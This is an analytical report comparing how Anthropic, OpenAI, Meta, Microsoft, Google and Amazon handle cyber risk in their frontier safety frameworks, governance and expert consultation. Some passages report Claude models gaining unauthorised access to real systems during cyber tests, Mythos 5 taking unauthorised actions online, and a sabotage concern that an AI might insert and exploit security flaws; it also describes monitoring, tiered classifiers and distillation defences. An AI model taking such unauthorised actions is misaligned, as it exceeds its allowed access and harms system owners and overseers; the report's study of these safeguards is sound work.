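Even if Anthropic had added such a category, the category would have committed the company to less than a threshold under the earlier versions. In 2023, Anthropic wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, so it refused to treat competitors' actions as a reason to relax its safety levels. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

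The current policy addresses a different concern, that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic therefore says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its clause on competitors with weaker safeguards. But every developer can make this argument about the others, so it gives none of them a reason to commit first.

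Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and already has, or is about to develop, what it calls a "highly capable" model. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at least as good. "Highly capable" means that the model meets the threshold for automated AI research, so skill at hacking alone would not trigger either promise.

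In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic made clear that it could also pause in any other circumstances it thought appropriate. This leaves it free to hold back a dangerous hacking model but does not require it to. OpenAI's framework is stricter on this point because it requires a halt at the Critical threshold.

### Who proposes and who approves

The Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of Anthropic's staff who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic who can choose some of its directors. Together with the chief executive and the board, they have the following roles:

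| Decision | Who prepares it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, in consultation with the Trust |
| Approving a Risk Report | Anthropic's own experts in the subject | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Trust |
| Approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers | Anthropic's own experts in the subject | The board and the Trust must also approve it |

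Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy before they take effect. At OpenAI, leadership approves changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the board can reverse them later. Anthropic's arrangement gives better protection against a chief executive who wants to loosen the rules just before a launch. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the same rule from version 2.0, so it predates the current policy. The board must also consult the Trust but can go ahead without its agreement.

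Board approval does not seem to have slowed revisions much. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were small. Readers can follow them because the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log what changed.

The board has a smaller role in decisions about particular models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Trust normally hear about a Risk Report after those two have approved it. The board and the Trust must approve it themselves only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. An extra check is sensible in that case because the company has the most to gain from a convenient argument.

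The Responsible Scaling Officer also has a lot of power for one employee. The officer proposes changes to the rules, interprets them, approves models under them and receives reports that someone has broken them. To limit this power, Anthropic lets staff report problems anonymously and to someone other than the officer. If a report is about the officer, at least one board member must receive it. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions.

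None of these roles is reserved for a cybersecurity specialist. Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Reports, and it usually also asks for comments from trusted outsiders, who need expertise in the risks the reports cover: weapons, sabotage and automated research. By contrast, OpenAI's compliance document names the chief information security officer among the people who can propose changes.

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Such a review may not cover cyber risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, is about the February report's argument on automated research.

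### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the company's models can do, how they behave, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. In February, it rated the risk in all four categories as low or very low, with substantial uncertainty about new chemical and biological weapons.

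These reports cover computer security mostly as part of other dangers. One concern in the February report's section on sabotage is that an AI system trusted to write important code might insert security flaws and exploit them. That section is about an AI acting by itself inside an organisation that relies on it. The report has no section on criminals using Claude to, for example, break into a hospital's computer systems.

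The August report also covers distillation, another route to misuse, in which someone collects a model's answers and uses them to train a different model. The copy may pick up some of the original's skills, but it will not have Anthropic's monitors or access limits. In a security-minded commentary on the report, rud.is (2026) describes how Anthropic tries to prevent distillation of Claude Fable 5, a model released in June. Anthropic summarises the model's reasoning before users see it. It also has a smaller model rewrite some of the explanatory text Fable 5 writes between tool uses, so that anyone trying to copy the model has less to train on.

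Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on transcripts from its products. The defences clearly reduced how much those models gained on cyber and coding tests, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. At the time of the report, they protected only Fable 5.

The August report also covers a stronger model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and had no current plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic might pull ahead of its competitors if it kept working on such models internally while they slowed down. OpenAI had just paused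 some internal work on Astra because of the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic's policy does not require a similar pause for a model it uses only in-house. Anthropic must publish an extra risk analysis if such a model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones, but greater hacking ability alone does not require one.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains Anthropic's goals for improving its protections. All full-time employees, the board and the Trust can read the full version, and the public gets a redacted one. Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments" and promises to report openly on whether it meets them. It can change the goals, but says it will try not to make one easier simply because it failed to reach it.

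Several of the goals that Anthropic summarises in its policy concern security:

- It wants to fund "moonshot" research projects, which look for unusual ways to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It plans to keep central logs of all critical work on developing its AI and have AI search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or by the models themselves.
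- It wants its own red team to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty programmes combined.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched the moonshot projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way. It had also finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are signs of work, but launching a research project is easy, and outsiders can learn little from it about whether the weights are safer.

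Most of these goals concern attacks on Anthropic, not attacks that customers carry out with Claude. The two problems overlap, because a thief who steals a model can run it without refusals or monitoring. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not need to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that the weapons threats behind the standard involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards than from theft. This argument is weaker for hacking, because a single spy agency with one stolen copy of a very capable model could do great damage. If Anthropic had set a cyber threshold, it would have had to address this case.

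### The compliance framework under California law

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks. The company published it on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail such plans under the new law.

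In its announcement, Anthropic lists "cyber offense" as one of the risks in the framework, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control. The framework uses tiers to judge how far a model's abilities have advanced in each area, and these tiers are Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's cyber thresholds. The framework also explains how Anthropic works to reduce the risks, protects its models' weights and responds to safety incidents.

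California requires large developers to publish a framework like this one, while the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Anthropic reserves the policy for the worst catastrophes and uses its compliance documents, including the framework, wherever a law defines catastrophic risk more precisely. OpenAI's compliance document, which responds to the same law, likewise covers much smaller harms than its Preparedness Framework. Serious cyberattacks can cause harm on this smaller scale much more easily than they can threaten humanity's survival, which helps explain why Anthropic includes them in the framework but not in the policy.

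Anthropic presents its voluntary policy as more ambitious than its legal framework, describing the policy as a statement of best practice that can go beyond what the law requires. For cyberattacks, the framework is now the more ambitious document, because it has tiers and the policy has none. Lawmakers did not necessarily choose the framework's limits, since Anthropic notes that the law gives developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. Anthropic does not state in the announcement who inside the company approves changes to the framework, so the board's power over the policy may not extend to the framework.

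### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, a decision that did not depend on a cyber threshold. It gave access to a limited group of partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model in defensive security work.

According to the AI vendor WaveSpeed, the system card says Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview because of "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks" compared with Claude Opus 4.6, its previous frontier model. Anthropic published its detailed findings on offensive cyber abilities separately, in the Glasswing announcement and a write-up by its red team. The Next Web reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

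Anthropic let defenders use the model first, which gave them time to fix these flaws before attackers could use it. But a small software company outside the programme had to wait for help that its larger competitors might already have had.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. Version 3.1 had no cyber category, and it had been in effect for five days when Anthropic published its separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview on April 7. However, Anthropic had just spelled out in that version that it could hold back a model for reasons not listed in the policy.

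This flexibility worked well for Mythos, because the company could react to what the model could do without waiting for it to cross a line written a year earlier. But outsiders cannot easily predict what Anthropic will do next time, or object if it releases an equally capable model more widely. OpenAI's handling of Astra was more predictable in one respect, because anyone could read the Critical threshold beforehand. In practice, the two companies took similar precautions and first limited their most advanced cyber functions to selected users.

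Anthropic widened access in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, describes a classifier (a program that sorts requests) that sends suspected offensive cyber requests to a weaker model. Vetted defenders can use the model's full abilities through its counterpart, Mythos 5. This is close to the tiered access that Anthropic said in version 2.2 it would consider, although it later dropped the passage about cyber operations.

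Anthropic has asked for criticism of where it draws the line between defensive and offensive requests, and for reports of tricks that get past the safeguards. Bansal writes that fewer than 5% of cases go to the weaker model, but that the classifier also stops some legitimate requests.

Less capable models can also do harm. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes attackers who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It judges each case by how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the attack. Anthropic argues that AI that helps throughout an attack poses a more pronounced risk than AI that writes exploits in bulk, which it thinks gets too much attention. It says such help lets people with few resources work faster and against more targets. This is a reason to keep monitoring ordinary accounts even when the strongest model is available only to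 a few.

Anthropic's models have also caused trouble without a malicious user. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. The testers had intended the models to run without cyber safeguards, but a mistake in another organisation's test environment had left them connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

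The nearest category in Anthropic's policy, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, covers sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. A break-in at an ordinary company would rarely qualify. A cyber threshold could address such break-ins, for instance by requiring stricter isolation before anyone tests a model with its safeguards switched off.

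## How do other developers' plans compare?

The main safety frameworks of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all include a cyber threshold, while Anthropic's does not. The latest known versions are Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (published by Google DeepMind on April 17, 2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 7, 2026) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026). Microsoft's framework has the same name as OpenAI's compliance document, but it is Microsoft's main plan for dangerous models.

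| Company | Cyber threshold | What happens when a model reaches it | Who approves changes to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The model helps enough with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale | Google protects the model's weights more strongly and releases the model outside the company only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates |
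| Meta | The model could contribute substantially to a very harmful attack, to the automated exploitation of zero-days in popular software, or to mass fraud | Meta releases the model only with proven safeguards; at the critical level, it also needs them to continue development | The Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer |
| Microsoft | High: meaningful help for less skilled attackers with highly disruptive attacks. Critical: help for low-skilled attackers to exploit major flaws, or for experts to defeat hardened targets in new ways | Microsoft must bring the rating down to low or medium, and pauses development and deployment if it cannot | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before adoption |

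Amazon defines its threshold by the attacker's skill. According to the Frontier Model Forum, which compiled its members' thresholds as of January 2026, a model reaches Amazon's threshold if it gives a moderately skilled person material help to find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation. Amazon's example is someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. The Forum's table does not include xAI, which makes the Grok models.

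### Meta starts from the harm

Meta's plan begins with three outcomes the company wants to prevent. One is a cheaper or easier attack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss. Another is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days, with similarly serious results. The third is fraud that does comparable harm, and Meta is the only company in the Forum's table with a threshold for large-scale fraud.

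For each outcome, staff describe how it could happen, list the abilities a model would need, and design tests for those abilities. In the zero-day scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find, and does so at much lower cost or in much less time. Staff therefore test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in large, real programs.

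Meta's testing starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges. The model gets ten attempts at each challenge, and a single success counts. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower and need not test further. This cut-off is more cautious than it sounds, because a model with a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁰).

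A model that reaches the cut-off in any category gets a provisional rating of high, and Meta does not deploy it as planned until the company has run harder tests. Meta's examples of results that would confirm the rating include breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without triggering an alert, and producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. The harder tests will matter more as models outgrow simple capture-the-flag challenges, as OpenAI's already have.

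Meta's rating also depends on how it plans to release the model. If Meta intends to publish the weights, staff train the model further to bring out its hacking skills, because anyone who downloads it could do the same. The same model could therefore be rated a high risk if released for download but a moderate risk as a chatbot. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta accordingly found the remaining risk acceptable specifically for that model's deployment in its Meta AI assistant.

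Meta argues that harmful outcomes change less over time than model abilities do, so a framework built on outcomes should last longer. Yet it reworded all three of its cyber outcomes between January and April 2026. One was previously an automated break-in at a fully patched corporate network that followed best security practice. Now the network needs only the security typical of its kind, but the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta did not include the rewording in its list of key changes.

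The list does mention a change to the main test for a dangerous model. In version 1.1, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. It now mainly asks whether the model could "substantially contribute" to one. This test is easier to meet, which makes the plan stricter, so Meta was justified on this point in calling the new version "more rigorous".

But Meta also replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" as the response to critical risk. The practical difference may be small, because Meta still forbids further development until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The security rule is more worrying, because at the critical level Meta promises to prevent theft of the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It does not attach this condition to the high level, which is less dangerous.

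### Microsoft and Google start from what a model can do

Microsoft first runs its most advanced models through benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. It does this at several points in development and at least every six months. Only models that show frontier-level abilities go on to a deeper assessment, which includes hacking. This saves effort on weak models but could in principle miss a model trained narrowly for hacking. Microsoft intends to move towards testing for dangerous abilities directly as the tests mature.

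Microsoft's and OpenAI's critical levels both refer to novel strategies against hardened targets. But a model can reach Microsoft's level by helping a well-resourced expert, while OpenAI's level describes a model that devises and carries out the attack itself.

After adding safeguards, Microsoft assesses the model again and requires a rating of low or medium. If this second assessment only repeats the ability tests, it closely resembles the method that OpenAI dropped as "flawed" in 2025. But Microsoft's promise to pause is firmer than most, because it covers both development and deployment and makes no exception for cases where competitors have weaker safeguards.

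Google has a single cyber threshold. In April it introduced a lower tier for significant but less severe harm, which covers only weapons and risks from AI research and misaligned models. For cyberattacks, Google instead relies on an alert set slightly below the threshold. When a model triggers the alert, staff examine the model more closely and prepare a response.

Before the general release of a model that has reached the threshold, Google must make a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that its safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. Google also recommends a security standard it calls Level 2+, which takes a level defined by the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It accepts that states might want such a model, but argues that, given automated defence and other adaptation by society, the benefits of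 stronger protection don't justify the harm to innovation. This argument is persuasive only if defenders can repair systems faster than a state can attack them with a stolen model.

Google requires safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring and user verification, only for releases outside the company. It has separate rules for risky internal use of models that might be misaligned. OpenAI's Critical threshold, by contrast, also triggers safeguards during development.

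Google and Meta differ partly in emphasis, because Google also traces possible paths to severe harm when it chooses its thresholds. The Forum thinks ability is easier to measure than outcomes, which are more directly linked to real damage but require realistic scenarios that are hard to write.

### How much worse than what?

All these companies also have to decide what to compare a model with. Google measures the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would make an attack much cheaper or faster than it could be without frontier AI. In both cases, the comparison is with an attacker who already has search engines and hacking tools, not with an unaided person.

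Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models that anyone can download. Amazon likewise counts only the help a model gives beyond what public research and tools provide.

Suppose a free model can already guide a novice through a serious attack, and a company builds one that is slightly better. The new model could cross Google's threshold but get a lower rating from Microsoft because it adds little to what the free model offers. Microsoft's comparison better shows what one release would change. But ten releases, each slightly better than the last, could make attacks much easier without any of them seeming to add much.

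The two methods may still lead to the same decision. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider that a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public. But it would still have to make a safety case, which someone could then check.

### Who controls the rules

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk confirm changes to the framework, rate each model's risk and decide on its deployment. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, so neither is an independent check on the other. At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates make the final decision on a model, and the framework is subject to independent internal audit. Unlike Anthropic, neither company requires a board vote to change its framework, although both boards have a general oversight role.

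Google does not say who approves updates or accepts a model's remaining risk. An online commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's new governance section "thin", which seems fair because the section is one paragraph long and names no officer or committee. All three companies refer to advice from outside experts, but none gives those experts a vote on the text.

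### The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report

The Forum published its report on managing cyber risk on February 13, 2026. It was the first in the Forum's series on safety frameworks to focus on a single kind of risk, and it drew on expert discussions among member companies.

According to the report, most members' thresholds cover variations of two dangers. A model might enable people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, or it might run an entire attack by itself. Developers generally set no thresholds for the help a model gives to highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though Microsoft's critical level is an exception. The Forum notes that these groups may be able to do the most harm.

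The Forum advises developers to work through the stages of an attack, find the steps where attackers get stuck and test whether a model removes those obstacles. It suggests testing for five abilities:

- planning an attack;
- discovering a new zero-day;
- developing complex malware;
- gaining further access inside a system;
- attacking a hardened target without human help.

It recommends combining several kinds of evidence but acknowledges that nobody yet knows exactly which combination shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Companies also use different tests. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that members cite, and seven of them appear beside only one company's name. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that outsiders would struggle to compare members' scores.

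Microsoft says it uses the Forum's reports and names an earlier one on risk categories and thresholds. Google lists the Forum's technical reports among the publications that informed its framework. But there is little sign that the cyber report, which mostly collects what members had already written, changed anyone's threshold. Google's and Microsoft's thresholds are worded as they were in the Forum's January record. Meta changed its wording after the report came out but does not credit the Forum.

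### How a 2025 study graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a percentage score on each of 65 weighted criteria, with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. The scores cover whole frameworks, not just their cyber provisions.

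Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

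As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices. The standard comes from earlier work led by one of the study's authors, and scoring against it requires judgement. But immature science does not explain the wide gap in governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer or involve its auditors without a better hacking test.

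The study's governance criteria include having people who advise management and challenge its decisions. The median score on having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because it described a similar position in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with a strong but undocumented internal check could score zero.

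Stelling and colleagues also warn that if companies judge risk relative to their competitors, standards could fall across the industry. Microsoft's method of comparison carries this risk, as do the clauses that let Google and OpenAI take other developers' weaker safeguards into account.

At least four of the graded companies have since revised their frameworks. Microsoft and Anthropic did so in February 2026, and Meta and Google in April. Anthropic, which received the study's highest score, has made further revisions, so that score applies to an older version. OpenAI still uses version 2 of its Preparedness Framework.

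Meta would probably score better now on having a risk officer, because it made a named executive responsible for assessing and reducing risk. However, that executive still needs the Chief AI Officer's approval to deploy a model. A grader would find much less to credit in Google's added paragraph on governance, which mentions reviews and escalation procedures but doesn't identify anyone who could challenge a decision.

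## Were outside cybersecurity specialists consulted in the drafting?

OpenAI says it talked to outside cybersecurity experts before publishing its April 2026 action plan. It also had outside help with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, but it hasn't said that any of those helpers specialised in cybersecurity. The evidence is clearer for the action plan, which is the less important document because it doesn't contain the cyber thresholds. No developer seems to have publicly identified an outside cybersecurity specialist who advised on the wording of a cyber threshold.

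Companies mention experts in many ways, some of which mean very little. It helps to ask of each mention who the experts were, whether cybersecurity was their field, whether they advised the company before it adopted the text, whether their advice changed anything, and whether they were independent.

| Document or body | Names | Cyber specialists? | Advice before adoption? | Visible change | Independent? |
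|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers to OpenAI's safety committee (May 2024) | Rob Joyce, John Carlin | Joyce, clearly | Possibly, for version 2 | None | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | None | Not stated | Yes | None in cybersecurity | Some work in the AI industry; the rest unclear |
| OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council (announced December 2025) | None | Yes, by design | Too late for version 2 | None | Unclear |
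| OpenAI's action plan (April 2026) | None | Yes, with national security experts | Yes | None | Unclear; some may be customers |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | None | Not stated | "Where appropriate" | None | Not required |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | None known | Version 2.2 promised to engage them | Not stated | None known | Not required |
| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework | None known | "Where relevant" | Possible, through workshops | None known | Not required |

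"Not stated" means that the company does not say whether it consulted outside specialists, and it may have done so. The column on changes, which would hold the most convincing evidence, is empty. None of these companies seems to have credited an outsider with a specific sentence about cyberattacks.

### The April 2026 action plan

OpenAI gives more detail about its advisers in this plan than in either of its frameworks. It describes them as cybersecurity and national security experts who worked in federal and state government and in large companies. It also says that its conversations with them informed the plan, so those conversations must have taken place before publication.

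But "informed" could mean that an adviser explained how ransomware gangs choose hospitals, or that one rewrote a page of the plan. OpenAI doesn't say how many people it spoke to, whether they saw a draft or where they disagreed with it.

The plan's contents are consistent with the experts having had some influence. Besides promising access to government defenders, OpenAI gives priority to security platforms, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and it starts with finance among the key sectors. The experts it thanks come from roughly these kinds of organisation. Perhaps they persuaded OpenAI that these defenders needed help most urgently. They may also have asked for access that their own employers wanted, or OpenAI may have intended to offer it anyway.

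The conversations don't seem to have produced a shared view of the threat. OpenAI lists "aligning on the threat model" with governments among its priorities for further work. It wanted governments to help validate the risks that competitors in hostile countries would quickly copy these abilities and that attackers were already spreading their work across several models and accounts. Identifying threats normally comes at the start of drafting, but OpenAI proposed doing some of it with governments after publishing the plan.

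Elsewhere in the plan, OpenAI calls outside expertise "essential", but it is referring to tests of its own defences against intruders. Its example is an expanded partnership with Microsoft, which is too closely tied to OpenAI commercially to count as independent.

OpenAI presents its October 2026 blueprint as building on this plan, so some of the advice may have carried over. But OpenAI cites its own investigations of the Hugging Face incident and other misbehaviour by its models as evidence that stronger standards are needed. A company can learn a lot from such investigations without asking outsiders to comment on a draft.

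### Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework

The best evidence that outsiders influenced a set of thresholds is OpenAI's April 2025 announcement, in which the company thanks "external researchers and industry peers" for their insights into the update. Some outsiders therefore contributed before OpenAI adopted the text. They could have included security researchers, but the framework also covers biology, chemistry and AI research, and OpenAI thanks the contributors as a group. "Industry peers" presumably means people at other AI companies, who know the subject but have an interest in rules their own employers could accept.

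In the framework, OpenAI lists "external consultations" among the experiences that gave it a clearer view of which risks to prioritise. OpenAI adds in a footnote that its threat models draw on information from its own teams and from external experts. Because OpenAI derives its thresholds from these threat models, an outside specialist could have influenced the High threshold without ever seeing the text, for example by explaining which parts of an attack take criminals the longest. Insiders would still have decided what to keep, since the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models.

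The footnote applies to all three risks that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI makes a firmer commitment about its research categories, which are abilities it studies but has not yet given thresholds. For these, it says it will develop threat models internally and "in collaboration with external experts". One category is long-range autonomy, and OpenAI's example is a cyberattack that a model carries out through a long series of actions without human direction. On paper, outside experts have a more definite role in OpenAI's work on autonomy than on cybersecurity.

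The second criterion for Critical, which covers devising and executing novel attacks from a high-level goal, is the same in version 2 as in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), so no outside adviser changed it in 2025. If an outside specialist helped word it, they did so by December 2023, but OpenAI was still using it to assess Astra almost three years later.

OpenAI describes the work behind the beta as internal. Its Preparedness team maintained the document, and the other teams OpenAI expected to help with safeguards, including Security and Policy Research, were also internal. OpenAI praises other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, but this doesn't show that they advised on the draft.

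The cyber levels in the beta show knowledge of the field, but this is poor evidence that OpenAI consulted outsiders, because a company with its own security staff could have written them without help. OpenAI justifies the High level by referring to the market for exploits, where weaker tools are already cheap and easy to buy. Its example of a valuable exploit is one that breaks into an iPhone without the victim clicking on anything. OpenAI also explains that it excluded the mere discovery of flaws from its definition of low risk because the harm comes when someone turns a flaw into an exploit and uses it.

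OpenAI did change two parts of the cyber wording in 2025. It narrowed the first Critical criterion from all software projects to many hardened systems, and rewrote the High threshold around the removal of "bottlenecks" that limit attackers. A security specialist might well have suggested either change, but OpenAI mentions neither in its list of 12 key changes, so readers don't learn why it made them or who proposed them. OpenAI had already used the idea of bottlenecks in the beta to justify its levels.

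OpenAI credited Meta's and Anthropic's frameworks in footnotes to the same document, so the lack of a similar note about cybersecurity is a little more significant. However, a published document is easier to cite than a private conversation.

Other experts commented only after the text was public, so their comments could affect only later versions. Fortune (2025) reported the day after publication that AI safety and security experts were split over the changes, and that several had praised OpenAI on social media for releasing the update voluntarily.

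In its August 2026 announcement about Astra, OpenAI says that "expert assessments" and its own tests led it to conclude that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It doesn't say there whether those experts were from outside the company. Even if they were, they were judging a model against a threshold that had been in place since 2025.

### "May", "will" and "where appropriate"

In its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" to help assess risks or decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. This does not commit OpenAI to consulting anyone. These tasks are also part of using a plan, and experts could do them without commenting on its text.

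Another passage describes outside input that is closer to drafting. When OpenAI identifies the risks the document should cover, it incorporates feedback "where appropriate" from academic researchers, independent experts, government agencies and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Outside specialists could therefore have influenced how OpenAI framed cyber offense as a risk. But OpenAI decides when feedback is appropriate, and it doesn't report whether it received any on cyber offense. It is also doubtful that the Forum counts as an outsider, since, as OpenAI acknowledges, the leading AI companies back it.

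Outsiders have no part in later changes to the document, which OpenAI's legal team manages with "relevant internal stakeholders".

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar. The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get an independent opinion on the evidence about a model, and OpenAI gives biological risk as its example of the expertise it might want. The procedure for changing the framework is also internal, so OpenAI could rewrite both of its cyber thresholds without first showing the new wording to anyone outside the company, and this would not break any of its written promises.

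A duty to consult would need firmer wording and a set place in the drafting process. For example, a company could promise that it *will* ask outside security specialists to comment on a threshold before adopting it. OpenAI's promise about its research categories is worded that firmly, but it concerns threat models in areas that don't yet have thresholds.

### What happened to the Frontier Risk Council?

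OpenAI announced the council on December 10, 2025, as a group of "experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners" who would work closely with its staff. OpenAI said the council would begin with cybersecurity and later expand to other risks. Members were to advise on the boundary between useful abilities and potential misuse, and OpenAI would apply what it learned from them to its tests and safeguards. It said it would share more soon.

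Eleven months later, OpenAI seems not to have published a list of the council's members, a record of any meeting or any of its advice. OpenAI doesn't mention the council in its April 2026 action plan, where it thanks cybersecurity experts, or in its May 2026 compliance document, which has a section on input from external experts. Either document would have been a natural place to mention the council if it had been active by then.

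OpenAI disclosed more about another advisory group. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published two months before OpenAI announced the Frontier Risk Council, introduced the members of a council on how the company's products affect people's emotions and mental health. Security work involves more secrecy than advice on healthy chatbot use, and some practitioners may not want attackers to know whom they advise. But OpenAI could still have said how many members the Frontier Risk Council had or what kinds of organisation they came from.

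OpenAI began informally consulting many of the well-being council's experts earlier in 2025, for instance while it was developing parental controls, but it disclosed this only when it announced the council. It may have consulted security practitioners in the same way, before or instead of setting up the Frontier Risk Council, so the lack of disclosure doesn't show that it consulted none.

Even an active council might not have helped draft anything. OpenAI said it would apply the council's advice to tests and safeguards, although advice on where useful abilities end and misuse begins could easily inform a capability threshold too. The council also came eight months too late for version 2, so it could have influenced only the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

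### The advisers with names

On May 28, 2024, OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said it would consult Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, and John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, according to *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024), a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE. Joyce is the clearest example of a named outside cybersecurity specialist advising OpenAI on safety.

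Fortune (2024) reported that the committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and further developing OpenAI's "processes and safeguards". It would then give its recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI would publish an update on those it adopted. The beta version of the Preparedness Framework was one of those processes, so Joyce or Carlin could have commented on it. But they could equally have worked on other safeguards, such as those that stop spies from stealing model weights. The 90 days ended in late August 2024, more than seven months before version 2 came out, and OpenAI names neither man in version 2 or its announcement.

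OpenAI also had a reason to advertise well-known advisers at that moment. Less than ten days earlier, according to Fortune, it had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. A company in that position would want to show that serious people were involved, whatever it then asked them to do. BusinessLIVE lists Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, as a member of the committee, so it also had security expertise of its own.

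Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and became a member of its Safety and Security Committee. He knows a great deal about cyberattacks and was in a good position to ask for a draft of version 2, but the rules don't guarantee that he saw one before leadership approved it. Because he was a director, any comments from him would have been internal oversight.

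Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025, while cyber operations were still on the watch list in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The council could have advised on whether to make cyber operations a threshold, but its existence is not evidence that Anthropic asked it to. National security is also a broader field than hacking, so a former defence official may understand a foreign government's aims well but be unable to judge how much a model helps its hackers.

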